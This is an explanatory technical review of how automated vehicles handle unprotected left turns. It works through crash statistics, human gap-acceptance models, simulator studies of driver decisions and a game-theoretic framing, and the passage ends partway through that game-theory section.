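# Unprotected left turns by connected and automated vehicles: predicting human drivers and setting safety margins

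## The unprotected left turn and where its uncertainty comes from

An unprotected left turn is one made across oncoming traffic without a reserved signal phase. The turning driver and oncoming traffic may both have a green light, which US engineers call a permissive green, or the junction may have only stop signs or no controls at all. The turning driver must give way and wait for a chance to cross. A protected turn removes most of the difficulty because its green arrow comes on only while oncoming traffic has a red light. Where traffic keeps to the left, the same problem arises with right turns.

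An unprotected left turn is hard to automate because its safety depends on what another person does over the next four or five seconds. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) list 21 behaviours that a self-driving system needs, from lane keeping to docking at a depot, and give the unprotected left turn the highest safety load. The vehicle has to keep clear of oncoming traffic, avoid pedestrians on the crosswalk and stay stable through a curve, all at once. The three researchers, who work at the self-driving company Torc Robotics, based the ranking on their engineering judgement rather than crash counts.

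A connected and automated vehicle (CAV) drives itself and exchanges data by radio with other vehicles or roadside equipment. Such communication, which can also include other road users, is called vehicle-to-everything (V2X). Radio can reveal a car hidden from the CAV's cameras, but only if that car has a transmitter. For years to come, much of the traffic a CAV meets will therefore be people whose plans it has to infer from their movements.

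### The turn, step by step

The two main vehicles are the turning vehicle, which turns left, and the through vehicle, which comes from the opposite direction and goes straight. Their paths cross at a patch of road called the conflict zone, and they collide if they are both in it at the same time.

The US Federal Highway Administration's *Task Analysis of Intersection Driving Scenarios* (2006) begins its account of a left turn on a yellow light with the driver recognising the junction as the place to turn. The driver then slows, signals, checks the traffic light and looks for people on the crosswalk across the road being entered, since the car will reach that crosswalk last.

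The driver waits for oncoming traffic, often inside the junction. *Approach Turn Crashes*, an advice page from the City of Fort Collins, Colorado, says drivers who pulled forward on green may legally stay there through yellow and into red until they are sure oncoming traffic is stopping. Many left turns therefore happen in the few seconds around a signal change, when oncoming drivers are deciding whether to stop.

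Next the driver chooses a gap in the oncoming traffic. Two durations decide whether it is long enough:

- Time to arrival is the time a vehicle needs to reach the conflict zone if it keeps its present speed.
- Clearing time runs from the decision to turn until the turning vehicle's rear has left the conflict zone.

Human drivers do not calculate either duration, and they differ in the gaps they accept. Researchers summarise a driver's habits by the critical gap, the gap in oncoming traffic that the driver is as likely to accept as to reject. An automated vehicle can compare the two durations directly and require a safety margin, which is time or distance beyond what the turn would need if the vehicle's prediction were right.

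The turning vehicle then starts to cross. Until the commit point, it can still stop short of the conflict zone. After that, braking may leave it standing in the path of the oncoming vehicle, so finishing the turn is usually better. The manoeuvre ends when the vehicle is in its new lane and clear of the crosswalk. Observers can then measure how close the vehicles came to colliding by the post-encroachment time (PET), the time between one vehicle leaving the conflict zone and the other entering it. Unlike PET, time to arrival is a forecast, and it becomes wrong as soon as the oncoming driver accelerates or brakes.

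### A worked example

For example, an automated vehicle waiting at rest to turn left might have to travel 15 m before its rear leaves the conflict zone. It starts moving 0.5 s after the decision to go and accelerates at 2 m/s². Distance from rest is half the acceleration times the square of the time, so 15 m takes √15 s, or about 3.9 s. With the delay, the clearing time is 4.4 s.

An oncoming car is 75 m from the conflict zone and travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), so its time to arrival is 5.0 s. The automated vehicle is travelling at 7.7 m/s as it clears the zone. Both speeds are typical of the nearly 7,000 such encounters that Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2017) extracted for *Analysis of Unprotected Intersection Left-Turn Conflicts based on Naturalistic Driving Data* from the records of radar-equipped cars and trucks, mainly around Detroit. Most of the through vehicles travelled at 12 to 20 m/s,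 and most of the turning vehicles crossed at less than 10 m/s.

If the oncoming driver holds speed, 0.6 s is left. If the driver changes speed at a steady rate a from the moment of the decision, the oncoming car covers 15t + ½at² metres in t seconds. Setting this distance equal to 75 metres and solving for t gives the arrival time.

| What the oncoming driver does | Arrival at the conflict zone | Compared with the 4.4 s clearing time |
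|---|---|---|
| Accelerates at 2 m/s² | 4.0 s | 0.4 s before the zone is clear |
| Accelerates at 1 m/s² | 4.4 s | nothing left |
| Holds 15 m/s | 5.0 s | 0.6 s left |
| Brakes at 1 m/s² | 6.3 s | 2.0 s left |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² | never | stops 19 m short |

In the top row, the automated vehicle still has 3 m to go when the other car arrives. The other driver would be going 82 km/h by then, which few people would do on a city street. But half that acceleration is enough to use up the whole 0.6 s, and a driver hurrying to beat a yellow light could plausibly accelerate that much.

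Even without any acceleration, 0.6 s is tight. In one encounter that Wang and colleagues reconstruct, the through vehicle was still 2.3 s away when the turning car crossed its line, and the through driver had no need to slow down. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Wang and colleagues measured from slightly before the turning car's rear was clear, but the difference is large.

### Two roles for the automated vehicle

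When the automated vehicle is the one turning, it has to predict whether the through driver will keep going, slow down, speed up, or change path, perhaps by turning off before the conflict zone. Its great advantage in this role is that it can wait for another gap if the current one looks doubtful, although waiting delays both it and the traffic behind it.

When an automated vehicle is going straight, it has right of way but must predict whether a human driver waiting to turn left will cross its path anyway. It cannot simply wait, as a turning vehicle can, because it is already moving towards the conflict zone. Braking for every car waiting to turn would delay and endanger the traffic behind it.

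In the reverse case, the automated vehicle is 75 m away, approaching at 15 m/s, and a human is waiting to turn. Braking firmly at 3 m/s², the automated vehicle needs 37.5 m to stop, so it must start to brake within 2.5 s of the human's decision. If the human pulls away in the same way as the automated vehicle did above, the turning car will have moved 4 m by then. A driver who creeps forward for a better view may also move 4 m. Planning to brake harder would give the automated vehicle more time to watch but leave less room for error at the end.

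At a yellow light, the turning driver expects oncoming traffic to stop, while the through driver expects the turning car to wait until the junction is empty. Both expectations are understandable, but they conflict, and both drivers can act on them at the same moment. The City of Fort Collins warns through drivers not to assume that the turning car will wait.

### How many crashes

Intersections account for roughly a quarter of US traffic deaths and about half of traffic injuries each year, according to FHWA's *About Intersection Safety*. Estimating the share from left turns takes more care.

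The usual official source is *Crash Factors in Intersection-Related Crashes* (Choi, 2010), a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It uses a national survey whose investigators went to crash scenes between 2005 and 2007 and recorded each crash's critical event, the event that made the collision unavoidable. The critical event was a left turn at an intersection in 485,649 of an estimated 2,188,969 crashes, or 22.2%.

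Articles about left turns often repeat a figure of 61%, which comes from the same table but uses a much smaller denominator. It is the share of left-turn crashes (485,649) among the 787,236 crashes whose critical event was turning left, turning right or crossing over at an intersection. That total excludes other intersection crashes, such as a car running into the back of a queue at a red light, so the 61% is not a share of all intersection crashes, or of all crashes.

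The 22.2% is also limited because the survey covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight in which at least one light vehicle had to be towed away. *Crash and injury prevention estimates for intersection driver assistance systems* (2019) nevertheless cites it as a share of all crashes in the United States. The survey's 2.2 million crashes are spread over three years, whereas the country had an estimated 5.8 million in 2008 alone. *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019) sorts most light-vehicle crashes into nine groups of scenarios, which together averaged about 5.0 million police-reported crashes a year, 24,534 of them fatal. One of those groups, crossing paths, includes left turns across oncoming traffic.

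Choi's figure also counts every left turn, including turns on a green arrow and turns out of a side road into the path of a car from the left. It misses some relevant crashes because the survey classifies each crash by the vehicle that investigators judged to have set it off. A turning car hit by someone who ran a red light would normally count as a crossing crash. The true share for left-turn crashes with oncoming traffic could therefore be above or below 22.2%, but these crashes are clearly a large part of the figure. The survey held 1,289 left-turn cases before weighting, and the 2019 study reconstructed 501 two-vehicle crashes of exactly this type from it, after discarding cases with missing information.

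*Left-turn crashes and motorcycle safety* (Teoh, 2023) found that crashes in which another vehicle turned left in front of an oncoming motorcycle made up 26% of fatal two-vehicle motorcycle crashes from 2017 to 2021, more than any other type.

### Three sources of uncertainty

In *Baseline Analysis of Driver Performance for Intersection Crossing and Crash Avoidance Applications*, a presentation from the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, Stevens (2018) notes that designers of intersection warning systems struggle to avoid needless alerts, partly because drivers' intentions are hard to anticipate. A prediction of what a driver will do can also fail because the driver has not seen the other vehicle, has misjudged it, or carries out a sound decision badly.

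Choi's data give a rough idea of how often each matters. Investigators assigned most crashes a single critical reason, the immediate reason for the critical event. The counts for male and female drivers add up to about 393,000 left-turn crashes with a specific driver-related reason.

| Reason assigned to the left-turning driver | Crashes | Share | Of these, at traffic signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate surveillance (looked poorly or not at all) | 216,000 | 55% | 51% |
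| Turned with obstructed view | 55,000 | 14% | 41% |
| False assumption of other's action | 50,000 | 13% | 85% |
| Misjudged gap or other's speed | 34,000 | 9% | 43% |
| Distraction or inattention | 25,000 | 6% | 50% |
| Illegal manoeuvre | 8,000 | 2% | 52% |
| Performance error (panic, overcorrection) | 2,000 | 0.6% | 32% |

Choi warns that the critical reason is subjective and may not be the cause of the crash, so only the large differences in the table are informative.

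A turning driver makes a false assumption when they misjudge the other driver's intent, expecting the other car to stop or turn off when it does not. About 54% of these left-turn crashes happened at traffic signals, but 85% of the false assumptions did. Signals lead drivers to expect certain actions from each other. The yellow light is a likely reason for the mistakes, although the survey did not record the colour of the light. An automated vehicle turning left at a signal could make the same mistake.

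Failures to see or judge are far more common. Poor looking, blocked views, misjudged gaps and distraction together make up 84% of the table. This matters most when the automated vehicle is going straight, because a driver who intends to give way will still pull out in front of a car they have not noticed. A driver who has noticed the car may still misjudge its speed. If the oncoming car in the example had been travelling at 17 m/s instead of 15 m/s, it would have arrived in 4.4 s, leaving none of the spare 0.6 s. Drivers also differ by age. Left turns made up 32% of surveyed crashes for drivers aged 65 and over, compared with 16% for those aged 21 to 24.

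Cars waiting to turn left from the opposite direction often hide the through lane behind them from both the driver and the vehicle's sensors. In the simulations for *Crash and injury prevention estimates for intersection driver assistance systems*, automatic braking on one of the two vehicles avoided at most 73% of the reconstructed crashes when the view was clear and 59% when a queue blocked it.

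The remaining source of uncertainty is execution. Performance errors hardly appear in the table, but the survey is poorly suited to finding them, because an investigator could easily attribute a slow start to a misjudged gap. They seem to deserve more attention, because if a human driver in the example accelerates at 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², the clearing time rises from 4.4 s to 5.0 s, exactly when the other car arrives.

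A through driver who has decided to stop can also brake late. The same simulations modeled drivers who respond to a warning, using reaction times from an earlier driving simulator experiment. The median was 0.93 s, but about one driver in six took longer than 3.2 s. At 15 m/s and 75 m from the conflict zone, the median driver can stop in time by braking gently, at 1.8 m/s². A driver who takes 3.2 s has 27 m left and must brake at more than 4 m/s², even though both drivers have the same intention and the same view of the road.

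## Measuring and modelling when human drivers accept a gap

When the oncoming car is 5.0 s away, as in the worked example, some drivers would turn and others would wait. An automated vehicle going straight needs to know the probability that a driver will accept the gap it offers. When the automated vehicle is the one turning, the same probability describes what the drivers queuing behind it expect it to do.

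### Estimating the critical gap

Researchers cannot observe a driver's critical gap directly, only the gaps the driver rejects and the one they accept. If a driver rejects gaps of 3.2 s and 4.1 s and then accepts one of 6.5 s, their critical gap is presumably between 4.1 and 6.5 s, provided they applied the same threshold throughout.

The simplest method pools the decisions of many drivers and fits an S-shaped curve to them, the logit:

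P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(g − c)))

Here g is the gap offered, c is the critical gap and b is the slope, which sets how sharply acceptance rises as gaps get longer. With a critical gap of 5 s and a slope of 1.5 per second, drivers accept 18% of 4 s gaps, 50% of 5 s gaps and 82% of 6 s gaps.

Pooling decisions across drivers can underestimate the share who would accept a given gap, because cautious drivers reject more gaps before they turn. Suppose half of all drivers accept any gap above 4 s, the other half accept any gap above 6 s, and traffic offers 5 s and 7 s gaps equally often in random order. Of 100 drivers in the first group, on average 50 meet a 5 s gap first and accept it, and the rest accept a 7 s gap. In the second group, 100 drivers reject an average of one 5 s gap each before accepting a 7 s gap. The pooled data at 5 s therefore contain 50 acceptances and 100 rejections, giving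 an estimated acceptance rate of one third, although half of all drivers would accept a 5 s gap.

Counting each driver once removes the bias. An analyst can do this by keeping only the first gap each driver meets, but that discards most of the data. Maximum likelihood estimation makes better use of the data. The analyst assumes that critical gaps vary across drivers according to a curve F, where F(g) is the share of drivers whose critical gap is below g. A driver whose longest rejected gap was r seconds and who then accepted a gap of a seconds contributes F(a) − F(r), the probability that a randomly chosen driver's critical gap lies between r and a. The analyst then finds the centre and spread of F that maximise the product of these contributions.

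For the driver who refused 4.1 s and accepted 6.5 s, a logistic curve centred on 5 s with a slope of 1.5 gives a likelihood contribution of 0.70, while one centred on 7 s gives 0.31, so this driver is evidence for the lower value. A driver who accepts the first gap gives only an upper limit on their critical gap. A driver who refuses 6 s and then accepts 5 s does not fit the method, so the analyst has to drop or adjust the record.

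Such drivers show that the slope can have two explanations. Each driver may have a sharp threshold that differs from other drivers', or each driver may be inconsistent from one gap to the next. Both produce the same curve for the population, but the difference matters for an automated vehicle watching one particular driver. A perfectly consistent driver who has just refused a 5 s gap will refuse another, whereas an inconsistent one may well accept it.

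Traffic engineers mostly avoid this by using a single number. The *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard US reference for estimating how much traffic a road can carry, uses a critical headway of 4.5 s for left turns on a permissive green. It adds a follow-up headway of 2.5 s, the time between two turning cars that use the same gap. According to a 2020 reply on HCM Volume 4, the manual's online companion, both values have been in the manual since 1985 and probably come from a 1977 study. The 6th Edition (2016), which preceded the current 7th, kept them because it did not update the method for signals.

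The manual is meant for calculating capacity, the number of cars that can turn in a given time. If oncoming cars arrive at random at q per second, capacity is q·e^(−qC) / (1 − e^(−qF)) cars per second, where C is the critical headway and F is the follow-up headway. With 600 oncoming cars an hour, capacity is about 830 turns per hour of green. Raising the critical headway by one second reduces it to about 700.

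On the illustrative curve above, only 32% of drivers would accept 4.5 s. The manual's figure is not quite comparable with the curve's, because it is measured from one oncoming car to the next, and a driver who sees the first car coming can already be rolling as it passes. 4.5 s is also not a safe target for an automated vehicle, since the one in the worked example needs 4.4 s to clear the conflict zone and would have a margin of only 0.1 s.

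### What each kind of data can show

The nearly 7,000 turns that Wang and colleagues extracted were recorded by 16 cars and 10 heavy trucks that drivers used for their ordinary trips and deliveries in 2009 and 2010. The instrumented vehicle was always the one going straight, so the drivers turning in front of it did not know they were being measured, unlike participants in a laboratory study.

Wang and colleagues conclude that drivers turn more conservatively when the oncoming vehicle is a truck rather than a car. The oncoming vehicle was still more than 12 s away when the turning vehicle crossed its path in 16% of the 5,780 turns in front of a truck, but in only 0.5% of the 1,055 turns in front of a car. Turning vehicles also crossed more slowly in front of trucks.

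They may be right, but the data include only turns that drivers made ahead of the through vehicle, not the gaps they refused. If trucks spent more of their time on roads with little traffic, the same pattern would appear without any extra caution. A margin of 12 s is so long that the driver hardly has to choose whether to turn.

Speeds, distances and remaining times did not differ significantly between summer and winter. Wang and colleagues suggest that a system designed for good weather can probably also handle these turns in a Michigan winter, but their evidence gives this only weak support. They defined winter as December to March, and only 15% of the year's car driving and 7% of the truck driving took place in freezing temperatures, so many of the winter turns must have been on ordinary dry or wet roads. Even if human drivers behave similarly in both seasons, the system might not be safe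 in winter if the automated vehicle's own tyres had less grip.

These records are also limited as a source for estimating a critical gap, because Wang and colleagues measured the time left when the turning car crossed the through vehicle's line, several seconds after the driver decided to turn. A car that crossed with 2.3 s left and had needed about 4 s to pull away and cross must have started with a gap of around 6 s. A car that was already rolling needed less time, and the records do not distinguish rolling cars from those that started from a stop.

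The baseline analysis by Stevens served instead to help design warnings that don't go off during normal driving. This takes more than knowing which gaps drivers accept, because drivers also differ in how late they brake and how briskly they set off.

Video from a drone or a tall building records every oncoming car, so an analyst can list each gap a driver refused before accepting one, as maximum likelihood estimation requires. However, a drone can film only one junction until its battery runs low, usually in daylight and decent weather, and the same driver rarely appears twice.

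Only repeated decisions by one person can separate inconsistent drivers from drivers who differ, and for those researchers have mostly turned to simulators.

| Source | What it captures well | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented through vehicles | Real turns at many junctions, all year round | Refused gaps, and the turning driver's identity |
| Drone or rooftop video | All the gaps each driver refuses and accepts | The driver's gaze, and repeat visits by the same driver |
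| Driving simulator | Many decisions per person at chosen gaps, with response times | Real danger, and usually older drivers |

### A decision as accumulated evidence

A logit curve gives the probability that a waiting driver will turn, but not when the turn would begin. An approaching automated vehicle needs to predict the timing too, because at 15 m/s it covers another 15 m for each second the driver deliberates. Evidence accumulation models predict both. They come from laboratory psychology, where researchers use them to explain simple choices, such as whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right.

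The idea is that a driver gathers noisy evidence for going or waiting until there is enough of it. In the commonest version, the drift-diffusion model, a single quantity D stands for the balance of evidence so far and changes according to

dD = v dt + σ dW

In each short interval dt, D moves by v dt, where the drift v is the strength and direction of the evidence at that moment. The term σ dW adds a random step, with σ setting its size. The driver goes when D reaches an upper boundary and waits when it reaches a lower one. The response time is the time D takes to reach a boundary, plus a short delay for seeing the car and moving the foot. Without noise, a driver would respond identically to identical gaps. Setting the boundaries farther apart makes decisions slower but less affected by noise.

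In the laboratory the evidence usually stays constant during a trial. At a junction it gets worse for going with every moment, because the oncoming car keeps coming. Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula, in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, published in 2022, therefore let the drift depend on the oncoming car's current time to arrival T and distance d:

v = α(T + βd − θ)

The weight β sets how much a metre of distance counts compared with a second of time. The threshold θ is where the evidence is neutral, so D tends to move towards going when the evidence is above θ and towards waiting when it is below. A large α means the driver responds strongly to the traffic relative to the noise.

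In the model, the boundaries also shrink as the car approaches, so weaker evidence is enough for a decision. This reflects the fact that a driver with 4 s left must decide sooner than one with 6 s or lose the chance to turn. Each boundary lies at a distance b₀ / (1 + e^(−k(T − τ))) from zero, which is close to b₀ when plenty of time remains, half of b₀ when T equals τ, and nearly zero when the car is about to arrive.

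Decision times can be used to test whether the boundaries shrink. If the boundaries are fixed, drivers should accept long gaps fastest, because strong evidence reaches the boundary sooner. If they shrink, drivers may take longer to accept a long gap because they have more time to decide.

### The left-turn experiments

Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula had 16 people aged 22 to 34 drive through a simulated town and stop at every junction. When a participant stopped to turn left, an oncoming car appeared 90, 120 or 150 m away, with a time to arrival of 4, 5 or 6 s, and held its speed. The participant could turn first or let the car pass. Response time was measured from the car's appearance to the first press on the accelerator, and only when the participant turned first.

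The experiment yielded 1,878 usable decisions, and participants accepted the gap in 47% of them. When the gap was 4 s and 90 m, they accepted it in 11 of roughly 200 trials. Participants were more likely to accept gaps that were longer in time or distance. Distance had an effect even when the time was the same, and its effect was larger than that of time over the ranges tested.

That last finding should concern anyone who designs a through vehicle, because at a fixed time to arrival, a more distant car is a faster one. A car 5 s away is 90 m away at 65 km/h and 150 m away at 108 km/h. People turned more readily in front of the faster car, although it gave them no more time and would have hit them harder. Individuals differed here too, with some relying mostly on distance and others hardly using it.

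Drivers took longer to go when they had more time, as the shrinking boundary predicts. Models with fixed boundaries matched the go-or-wait decisions just as well but did not reproduce this pattern in the timing. Zgonnikov and colleagues then predicted each of the nine combinations of time and distance by fitting the full model to the other eight. The predictions were good except for the timing at 4 s and 150 m, where the oncoming car was travelling through a town at 135 km/h.

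Movement was an imperfect sign of the driver's decision. In up to 15% of the trials counted as going, the driver may have pulled forward soon after seeing the car and then stopped to let it pass. The recordings did not show whether these drivers had changed their minds or had already decided to wait and were inching forward.

A follow-up tested what happens when the oncoming car changes speed. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, told 19 participants aged 22 to 28 that the oncoming car drove itself, and showed it with empty seats. A truck in front of the participant moved off and revealed the car 80 m away, with a time to arrival of 4.5 or 5.5 s. A quarter of a second later, the car either held its speed or began one of four manoeuvres, braking or accelerating at 4 m/s². Two were nudges, in which the car braked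 for one second and regained its speed in the next, or accelerated for one second and then slowed to its original speed. In the two long manoeuvres, it braked or accelerated for two seconds. Each participant made 200 decisions about whether to accept the gap.

The regression coefficients in the article imply these acceptance rates for a typical participant:

| Oncoming automated car | 4.5 s away at first | 5.5 s away at first |
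|---|---|---|
| Accelerates for 2 s | 13% | 48% |
| Accelerates, then brakes | 22% | 64% |
| Holds its speed | 25% | 67% |
| Brakes, then accelerates | 35% | 77% |
| Brakes for 2 s | 60% | 90% |

The difference between holding speed and accelerating briefly could be due to chance, but the other effects are clear. For a car that held its speed, the coefficients give a critical gap of 5.1 s and a slope of 1.8 per second, close to the illustrative curve above. The data cover only two starting times, though, so the slope is estimated from little more than two points.

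Drivers who decided to go pressed the accelerator after about 0.6 s on average. Those who decided to wait pressed a button on the steering wheel and took about a second longer. This time the researchers found no evidence that a longer gap slowed decisions to go when the car held its speed, so the model did not need a shrinking boundary to explain such an effect. The best of eight model variants had fixed boundaries and no separate term for acceleration, which suggests that drivers noticed the car's braking only through its effect on distance and time to arrival.

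That model did need an initial bias towards going. D started two thirds of the way from zero to the upper boundary, perhaps because participants knew that all these trials would end in a left turn.

The fitted values are α = 0.55 and β = 0.005, with a neutral point θ of 6.8 and boundaries at plus and minus 1.3. In the worked example, the car is 5.0 s and 75 m away, so the drift is 0.55 × (5.0 + 0.4 − 6.8), or about −0.8 per second, which favours waiting. But D starts at 0.87, not far below the upper boundary, and with noise of standard size (σ = 1) it would reach that boundary first about half the time if the drift stayed constant. The drift keeps falling as the car comes closer, so the model's probability of a turn is somewhat lower than half. In this model, drivers who turn mostly do so at once, on their initial leaning, before the negative drift has moved D far from the upper boundary.

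Long braking produced the most troublesome behaviour. With a 5.5 s gap, most participants turned within the first second as usual, but a smaller group hesitated and turned late, once the car had clearly slowed. The model reproduced both groups. A through vehicle that brakes out of caution may therefore encourage the turn it was guarding against, after it has already lost some of its options. Participants who waited also pressed a button for "confusing, weird, or unintuitive" behaviour far more often after long braking than in any other condition.

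Zgonnikov and colleagues fitted the model without either nudge, and it still predicted the nudges' effects on decisions fairly well. When the car braked and then sped up again, the model overestimated how long people took to decide to wait by 0.3 to 0.4 s. The researchers had to leave out many trials because, in 30% of decisions to go, the participant was following the truck and was already pressing the accelerator before the oncoming car came into view.

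### How sure drivers are

A driver who turns despite having doubts might hesitate halfway, so it would help to know how confidence varies with the gap. In *Are you sure?*, Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024) had 17 drivers make left turns in a similar simulator, again with a truck that moved away to reveal one oncoming car. The car was 70 or 90 m away and would arrive in 5.5 or 6.5 s, at speeds of 39 to 59 km/h. Participants pressed one button to go or another to wait, carried out the decision and then rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

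The article plots acceptance rates without listing them, but its regression coefficients allow a reconstruction. The article labels the regression logistic. Bontje (2023), in *Are you sure?*, the master's thesis behind it, describes the same coefficients as linear, and the small standard errors make sense only on that reading. They then imply the following rates:

| Distance at first | 5.5 s away | 6.5 s away |
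|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 21% | 39% |
| 90 m | 59% | 78% |

An extra 20 m of distance raised gap acceptance as much as an extra 2 s of time. With 5.5 s available in both cases, drivers chose to go nearly three times as often in front of a car travelling at 59 km/h as in front of one at 46 km/h. Drivers' reliance on distance in the 2022 experiment was evidently not just a result of its extreme speeds.

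Among people who went, each extra second of gap raised the confidence rating by about 0.7 points at a given distance and response time. Among people who waited, it lowered the rating by about 0.4 points, since passing up a long gap feels more doubtful than passing up a short one. Faster decisions tended to be more confident, but the correlation between response time and confidence was modest (−0.27).

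Little of this was visible from outside. There was no evidence that a given participant's confident turns were faster. The path varied somewhat more after hesitant decisions to go, but an automated vehicle would need to know the driver's usual path to detect this. Bontje reports that in 3.4% of left turns, participants did the opposite of what they had just indicated with the button.

Bontje and Zgonnikov also compared models with a single evidence accumulator to models with two that race each other, one for going and one for waiting. Decisions and response times alone could not distinguish them, but the confidence ratings were better explained by a single accumulator that kept gathering evidence for about a second after the decision. If that is right, drivers keep evaluating the oncoming car as they pull out, which fits with their occasional changes of mind.

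The timing results are harder to trust. Average response times were 1.7 s for going and 2.3 s for waiting, against about 0.6 s and 1.6 s in the nudging experiment. Much of the difference for going must come from what the researchers measured. In the thesis, the accelerator was already moving before the button press in 47% of participants' decisions to go. The fitted delay for seeing and moving, which is supposed to exclude the decision, was 1.5 s in this study and 0.2 s in the nudging experiment. An accumulation model can match both sets of data by lengthening that delay, but its account of what drivers do in the meantime then becomes less informative.

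The critical gap also differed. At 80 m, halfway between the two distances, the coefficients give 6.0 s, nearly a second more than in the nudging experiment at the same distance, although both studies came from the same university and used much the same scene. Drivers may adapt to the gaps on offer, which were 5.5 and 6.5 s in this study and 4.5 and 5.5 s in the nudging experiment. Having to press a button before going may also have made them more careful. The critical gap therefore seems to depend on the setting as well as the driver, and an automated vehicle that used a value measured in another setting could easily be wrong by a second.

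### How well the models hold up

*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply accumulation models to turning, overtaking, braking, steering and pedestrian crossing. Of these, 23 share at least one author with the review, so it is largely researchers' assessment of their own work, though a candid one.

Accumulation models perform best on timing. The main alternative is a fixed threshold, under which a driver acts as soon as some quantity, such as the apparent growth of the car ahead, passes a set level. Under accumulation, a weaker signal that lasts longer can trigger the same response. Seven publications compared the two. Five supported accumulation, one found that it gave a partial improvement, and one, on pedestrians, supported the threshold. The five are not independent, since two analyse the same data and the other three share an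 author.

None of the seven comparisons concerns left turns. The three left-turn publications in the review tested accumulation models only against other accumulation models, so they cannot show whether a plain logit curve would predict the decision equally well. There is reason to suspect that it often would, because in the 2022 experiment even the simplest accumulator matched the decisions, and the more complex ones did better only on response times.

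Accumulation models have no consistent advantage over other models elsewhere either. In one study, a statistical regression predicted the timing of braking better than an accumulation model did. In another, a model containing an accumulator beat data-driven models at predicting vehicles' paths but not at predicting who would go first. The review's evidence on shrinking boundaries is mixed, as it is in the left-turn experiments. Models need shrinking boundaries in some studies but do as well without them in others.

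Most publications that estimated parameters pooled all their participants into one average driver. If one participant judges gaps by distance and another by time, the average may describe neither of them. Only ten of the 28 publications tested a model on data not used to fit it. Both of Zgonnikov's left-turn experiments are among the ten, but they withheld conditions rather than participants, so neither shows how well the model predicts new drivers.

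Bontje and colleagues also point out that an automated vehicle on the road would often not know when a driver began accumulating evidence. In the simulator, accumulation starts when the oncoming car appears at a known instant, but a real driver has often been watching the traffic for some time before reaching the junction. Without a clear starting point, the model's prediction of when the driver will move is much less precise. For now, the models seem better suited to generating realistic drivers in simulations, where they can replace a fixed reaction time, than to predicting what the driver across the junction will do next.

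### Whether people treat automated vehicles differently

All these estimates would need revising if people accepted different gaps in front of an automated car. The two Delft experiments just compared can't establish whether they do, because neither included both kinds of car. Participants who knew that the oncoming car was automated accepted gaps nearly a second shorter, but the experiments also differed in the gaps on offer and in how participants gave their responses.

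*In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) directly compared how people responded to supposedly automated and human-driven oncoming vehicles when overtaking on a two-lane road. Thirty participants followed a slow car and decided whether to pass it before an oncoming vehicle arrived. The oncoming vehicle was 240 or 280 m and 6 or 10 s away. In one session, participants believed that it drove itself. In the other, they believed that the experimenter was driving it from a second simulator in the same room, where the experimenter turned a disconnected steering wheel. The same software controlled the vehicle in both sessions, so only the participants' belief and the vehicle's appearance differed.

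In 3,438 overtaking decisions, there was no evidence that gap acceptance depended on whether the vehicle was automated or human-driven. This result is moderately uncertain. If half of participants would accept a gap in front of an automated vehicle, the 95% range for the share who would accept it in front of a human-driven one is about 47% to 59%. This rules out a very large average difference in either direction, though individuals varied considerably. Brief braking by the oncoming vehicle also made no detectable difference, unlike in the left-turn experiment, so results from one manoeuvre do not necessarily apply to the other.

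In earlier studies of other manoeuvres, the results varied with what participants had been told beforehand. As Mohammad and colleagues summarise them, two studies found that drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of automated vehicles, and both had told participants how such vehicles would behave. Three studies that gave no such information found no difference. Drivers' beliefs about what a car will do seem to matter more than whether it is labelled as automated.

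Outside the laboratory, people form those beliefs from experience. Mcity's *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (2022), from the University of Michigan's research centre for automated driving, reports many complaints in Phoenix and San Francisco that automated vehicles took too long over unprotected left turns. Drivers who come to expect hesitation from these cars might also expect them to brake for anyone who turns across their path, and so accept shorter gaps. The overtaking experiment could not detect such learning, because its participants rated their familiarity with automated vehicles at only 2.4 out of 5.

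## Modelling two drivers who respond to each other

A gap acceptance curve treats the oncoming car's movement as already determined. That was true in the left-turn experiments, where software drove the oncoming car without responding to the participant. But Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* that some real through drivers slow down to let a turning car go first, while others adjust their speed to keep it from turning.

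A curve fitted to recorded turns does not show whether the through driver braked to make room. If a driver turned into a 4 s gap and the through driver braked, the turn is still recorded as an accepted gap of 4 s. An automated vehicle that copied the turn would need 4.4 s to clear the conflict zone, as in the worked example, so a through driver who did not brake would hit it.

The two decisions also depend on each other. In the nudging experiment, participants turned far more often when the oncoming car braked for two seconds than when it held its speed. To predict the turning driver, an automated vehicle must therefore also predict the through driver, whose choice in turn depends on what they expect the turning driver to do. Game theory can be used to solve for both choices together.

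### The turn as a game

A game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player, including delay, discomfort and danger. In the simplest game of a left turn, the turning driver either goes or waits, and the through driver either keeps speed or brakes. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the turning driver's first.

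| | Through driver keeps speed | Through driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Turning driver goes | −10, −10 | 3, −1 |
| Turning driver waits | 0, 2 | −1, −1 |

If both drivers go, they have a collision or narrowly avoid one. If both wait, they lose time unnecessarily. In the other two outcomes, one driver gets through promptly and the other gives way.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. "Go" and "brake" form one, because the turning driver would drop from 3 to −1 by waiting and the through driver would drop from −1 to −10 by keeping speed. "Wait" and "keep speed" form another. These are the two possible orders of passing, and the definition does not determine which will occur.

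In a third Nash equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. The turning driver goes 25% of the time and the through driver brakes 71% of the time, which leaves each indifferent between their two actions. Both would proceed in 7% of encounters and both would yield in 54%. This is hard to believe as a description of traffic. It also oddly implies that a turning driver in a greater hurry would be no more likely to go, because the turning driver's probability of going depends only on the through driver's payoffs.

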